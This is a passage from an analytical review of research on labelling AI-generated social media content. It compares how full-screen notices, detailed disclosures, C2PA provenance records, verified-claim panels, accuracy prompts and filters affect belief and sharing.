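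The full-screen notice reduced the share of people who said they had seen each post, from 46% to 39% for the first and from 67% to 43% for the second. The small label made no significant difference. Among people who remembered the posts, neither label changed how accurate they thought the posts were or how likely they were to share them.

Lockhart and Tessono recommend the full-screen notice because it limits the reach of AI content and people think it works. It does limit reach, but the experiment didn't compare true and false posts, so it doesn't show that the notice improves judgement. The experiment could also have missed an effect on belief, because the researchers asked about belief only if people remembered the post, and people who remove a notice to see a post may be more curious or trusting than those who scroll on.

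People's opinions of the labels were a poor measure of the labels' effects. Of those who saw the full-screen notice, 60% called the labelling effective, compared with 39% of those who saw the small label and 39% of those who saw no label.

A label's prominence may matter less when the label is about whether content is true. Lockhart and Tessono describe a 2024 experiment by Gruzd, Mai and Soares in which 1,500 people saw false posts about the war in Ukraine. A footnote warning and a blurred cover both reduced engagement, with no significant difference between them. The footnote may have been enough because it gave people a reason not to engage. An "AI-generated" label gives them a weaker reason, since people often enjoy content they know is AI-made.

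### Longer explanations

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions*, tested three levels of label detail on 105 people, nearly all undergraduates. The basic label said only that an image was AI-generated. The second label also described the image and named the AI model. The most detailed label added that the image might not accurately represent real events.

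On a five-point scale, participants rated the most detailed label 0.7 points clearer than the basic one and over a point more informative. But more detail had no significant effect on how believable they found the images, or on whether they wanted to like them, share them or find out more. The researchers analysed only the six AI images, not the real ones mixed in, so the study can't show whether the labels helped people tell the two apart.

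The subject of the image had more effect than the label. People found pictures of protests, police and robot troops less believable than pictures of mountains, animals and portraits, and were more interested in learning about them. There were three images of each kind, so the difference could be due to the particular pictures, but it fits the theory that people think harder when more seems to be at stake. If so, a platform might get people to check more by labeling a few important posts than by putting a longer label on every post.

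*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment that measured whether people looked at a source. Participants read news articles made with AI's help and could spend a token to reveal the news report behind each one. The analysis covered 34 people, who each read four articles without a disclosure and then eight with either a one-line or a detailed disclosure.

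| Disclosure | Share of articles whose source people checked | Share of sessions after which people would subscribe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 50% |
| One line | 42% | 44% |
| Detailed | 46% | 28% |

The extra checking could be due to the order of the articles rather than the disclosure. The articles without a disclosure always came first, and participants believed that they had a limited number of tokens for checking. Anyone who saved tokens would have checked more of the later articles, whatever the disclosure said. In interviews, eight people mentioned spending a token because they had reached the last article. Interest in the topic was a reason for checking for 22 people, and trust was a reason for 19.

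The detailed disclosures also lowered trust in lifestyle articles, even though they included a statement that human editors had reviewed the text. In Altay and Gilardi's headline experiment, definitions that mentioned a journalist removed the penalty for AI. Perhaps a long notice about AI makes readers suspect a problem, whatever its content. All the articles came from reports by mainstream news organisations, so we can't tell whether the disclosures helped readers spot bad ones.

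Most people may not read long notices outside a laboratory. Prajod and colleagues told participants to read the disclosure before each article, but six of the original 40 said they had missed or skipped it at least once. About two thirds of the rest preferred the detailed version, and most of those who preferred the one-line version wanted the option to open more detail. Instagram and YouTube hide some of their labels behind a click or two, so a short visible notice with optional detail would still be an improvement there.

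### Credits for what AI changed

Extra detail in a label is most useful when it concerns the part of an image that supports the claim. A photograph of a burst dam is still good evidence that the dam burst if AI only removed a scratch, but it is no evidence if AI added the water. Both pictures could carry the same "AI info" label today.

*When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) notes that the second draft of the EU's Code of Practice suggested a common icon with a second layer of information about what had been manipulated. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk and Karahalios, 2026) describes a more elaborate version. Creators say which AI techniques they used and why, and outline the parts of the image that AI changed. Viewers can read this record, compare it with an automatic detector's result and blur the altered parts.

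The main difficulty is getting accurate credits. Fifteen creators each uploaded three images about a conflict between the US and Iran, with notes on how each image was made. For a fully AI-generated image of an airstrike, six marked nearly the whole image as AI-made, three marked part of it and six marked nothing. Nine chose "scene simulation" as the technique, but two chose "visual enhancement" and one chose "audio cleanup", although the image was a still. These creators had no reason to deceive anyone, but someone who did could admit to a small edit to look honest about an image that AI had made entirely.

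The detector could not make up for this. In the researchers' tests, it caught 73% of fully generated images but only 35% of partly edited ones, for which such credits would help most.

In a separate study, 15 viewers each rated nine posts. In 26 of the 135 ratings, the viewer was comfortable with the post's disclosure but had little trust in the image. This is encouraging, because a frank disclosure is no reason to believe that an airstrike happened. Viewers also found an image without AI the most credible, and a partly edited one much more credible than a fully generated one. But the three images had different content, and no group saw ordinary labels. The study also didn't test whether viewers could tell true claims about the conflict from false ones.

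### Records of a file's history

According to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), provenance records such as Content Credentials can show not only whether AI was involved but also who or what made a file, when and where it was made, and whether anyone edited it. The date alone could reveal that the flood photograph is ten years old, which an AI label could not.

*Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng et al., 2023) tested provenance records with both true and false claims. Its 595 participants in the US and the UK rated nine posts in a Twitter-like feed, then rated them again with an icon that opened the file's history. Two of the images were deceptive composites, and their records showed the original pictures. Belief in the claims about these two images fell by 0.92 and 0.82 points on a five-point scale.

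About half of the participants saw a feed in which every record was complete and valid. For the others, some records were "incomplete", which can happen when someone edits a file with a tool that doesn't update the record, or "invalid", which means someone has tampered with the record. The table shows how belief changed once people could see the records.

| Record | Posts with true claims | Posts with false claims |
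|---|---|---|
| In order, in a feed without faulty records | +0.02 | −0.35 |
| In order, in a feed with some faulty records | +0.20 | −0.25 |
| Incomplete | −0.45 | −0.86 |
| Invalid | −1.24 | −0.57 |

In the first row, belief in false claims fell and belief in true ones hardly changed, which is what a good label should achieve. This is stronger evidence of better discernment than there is for any of the plain AI labels. It isn't conclusive, because no group rated the posts twice without records, so a second look alone might have changed some ratings.

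The last two rows show what can go wrong, though each figure in them comes from a single post. The true claims allow a better comparison because participants saw the same news articles with different, randomly assigned records. An "incomplete" mark lowered belief in one true article by 0.43 points, and an "invalid" mark lowered belief in another by 1.16. People seem to have thought that a fault in the record meant the story was faulty too. One participant suggested replacing "incomplete credentials" with "unreliable source".

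That misreading could be common on real platforms, because the 2026 upload test found that files lose most of their provenance signals when uploaded. If platforms marked every damaged record as a problem, they would cast doubt on many genuine photographs.

People can also trust an intact record too much. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* notes that C2PA, the standard behind Content Credentials, was not designed to determine authenticity. Its specifications guarantee only that software can detect tampering with the record and changes to certain parts of the file. A photograph of a staged scene can still have an intact record. Some signatures are also more secure than others, and *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) says there is no guidance yet on how to show users this difference.

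A larger experiment, *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries*, involved 6,114 people from the audiences of six news sources in the US, the UK and Norway. Participants considered images more credible with a provenance label, but a test of calibration would also need images that don't deserve trust.

### Showing whether anyone has checked the claim

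An AI label covers how content was made and a veracity warning covers whether it is accurate, so a platform could show both together. The clip of the dam might be labelled "AI-made, flood confirmed by the water authority" or "AI-made, no confirmed flood". The old photograph might be labelled "Real photograph, taken ten years ago". Leibowicz, who works on media integrity at the Partnership on AI, argues for labels that cover both accuracy and the method of manipulation. She reports that some people from industry said at a workshop in March 2024 that most of the labels they had tested did more harm than good and made people distrust accurate content.

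Labels and defaults meant to make people check are still mostly proposals. Wittenberg and colleagues' hybrid labels combined the two messages but appeared only on misleading posts. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a proper test, using true and invented texts about silk, matcha tea and quantum computing. Each of the 81 participants rated three texts from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). One had no label, one had an AI label, and one had a panel showing how many of its claims had been verified and from which sources.

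| Shown with the text | True texts | Invented texts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.78 | 6.28 | −0.50 |
| AI label | 6.70 | 5.04 | +1.66 |
| Panel of verified claims | 8.08 | 3.93 | +4.15 |

The AI label's surprisingly good result here is probably due to the topics. The only true text without a label was about quantum computing, and so was the only invented text with an AI label. If people found the quantum texts about one point less believable than the others, that would explain the whole difference between the first two rows. The same problem would have made the panel look slightly worse than it was, so its advantage is harder to dismiss.

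The panel had a different advantage in that it was always right. The researchers set it by hand to show verified claims for true texts and none for invented ones, so it's no surprise that it helps people who can't tell the texts apart.

Their automatic system for scoring texts was much less reliable. On 200 answers from a language model, its scores separated right answers from wrong ones hardly better than guessing (AUC 0.54). One reason is that a search can find plenty of pages that support popular misconceptions. Better models and searches may improve on this, but a wrong "verified" panel could do more harm than a wrong AI label because people rely on it so heavily.

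Human checkers are more dependable but slower, so most posts would need a "not yet checked" label. In Pennycook and colleagues' experiment, people stopped treating unstamped headlines as safer once both "TRUE" and "FALSE" stamps were in use, which suggests that they can handle such a label. X's Community Notes spreads the checking among volunteers. According to Leibowicz, they write notes about a post's context, source or use of AI, and X shows a note if raters from different political sides agree on it. Volunteers can therefore state directly that an event described in a post, such as a dam burst, did not happen.

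### Prompts to stop and think

A platform can remind people to think about accuracy without knowing whether a post is true. In research by Pennycook and Rand that Feng and colleagues cite, simple prompts of this kind nearly tripled the gap between people's willingness to share true headlines and false ones. Tripling can still be a modest change if the gap starts small, for instance from three percentage points to nine.

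These prompts suit cases where people could recognise a false story but share it without thinking. Such cases may be common with AI content too, since people can doubt a labelled post and still be willing to share it. A prompt won't help much with a realistic video of a burst dam unless it leads people to look for a report from the town. As with disclaimers, people may also learn to ignore the prompts.

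"Cognitive forcing" designs ask more of people, for example by making them commit to an answer before seeing the AI's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several such designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) and found that people relied on wrong advice less than when the advice came with a simple explanation. However, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The benefits were also larger for people who enjoy thinking, who may need the help least.

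In Bo and colleagues' experiment, everyone committed to an answer first, but participants still often switched to wrong advice. Asking people to answer first would also be tiresome in a feed. If each question took five seconds, someone who watched 100 clips would spend more than eight minutes answering. A platform could ask only when someone is about to share a post that looks like news, because a mistake would then affect other people.

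People may learn more if they find out whether they were right. In a randomised experiment, *Feedback and education improve human detection of image manipulation on social media* found that feedback made people better at detecting manipulated images, and that educational material was not significantly better than feedback alone. A platform could occasionally ask people whether a clip is AI-made, then show them the label. That would teach them to recognise AI, which helps with the dam clip but not the old photograph. Asking whether the event happened would train them better, but the platform could use only posts that someone had already checked.

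### Filters and recommendations

Filters change what people see without asking them to judge it. The music streaming service Deezer has gone furthest. It labels fully AI-generated tracks, keeps them out of its recommendations and gives listeners a switch to filter them. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026), Deezer reports receiving nearly 90,000 of these tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days.

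Each listener can choose whether to use the switch, while the exclusion from recommendations applies to everyone. AI tracks make up only 1–3% of streams, but this doesn't show that either measure works, because most new tracks by unknown artists get few plays anyway, and up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent.

A filter makes sense for music because a song isn't true or false the way a flood report is. People who dislike AI music can use the filter to hear less of it. TikTok and Pinterest also have settings for seeing less AI content, but their feeds include posts that make factual claims. There seem to be no public figures on how many people use these controls. If they are off by default, many people will probably never turn them on.

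To see how a filter would affect people's beliefs, suppose someone reading the feed of 1,000 posts believes 60% of the true posts and 30% of the false ones, and the filter removes all 200 AI posts.

| | No filter | All AI posts removed |
|---|---|---|
| Posts in the feed | 1,000 | 800 |
| Share of posts that are false | 28% | 20% |
| False posts believed | 84 | 48 |
| True posts believed | 432 | 384 |

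The person believes 36 fewer false posts but misses 48 true ones that they would have believed. Whether that is better overall depends on what the posts are about, and the person is no better or worse at judging the 800 that remain. A filter that hides only the altered parts of an image, as in *Unspectacular Feed*, would at least let people judge the caption and the account.

Filters also depend on labels, because a platform can't remove an AI post that it hasn't identified. If it identifies only a third of them, 133 AI posts stay in the feed, and someone who has asked not to see AI content may be especially likely to believe they're real.
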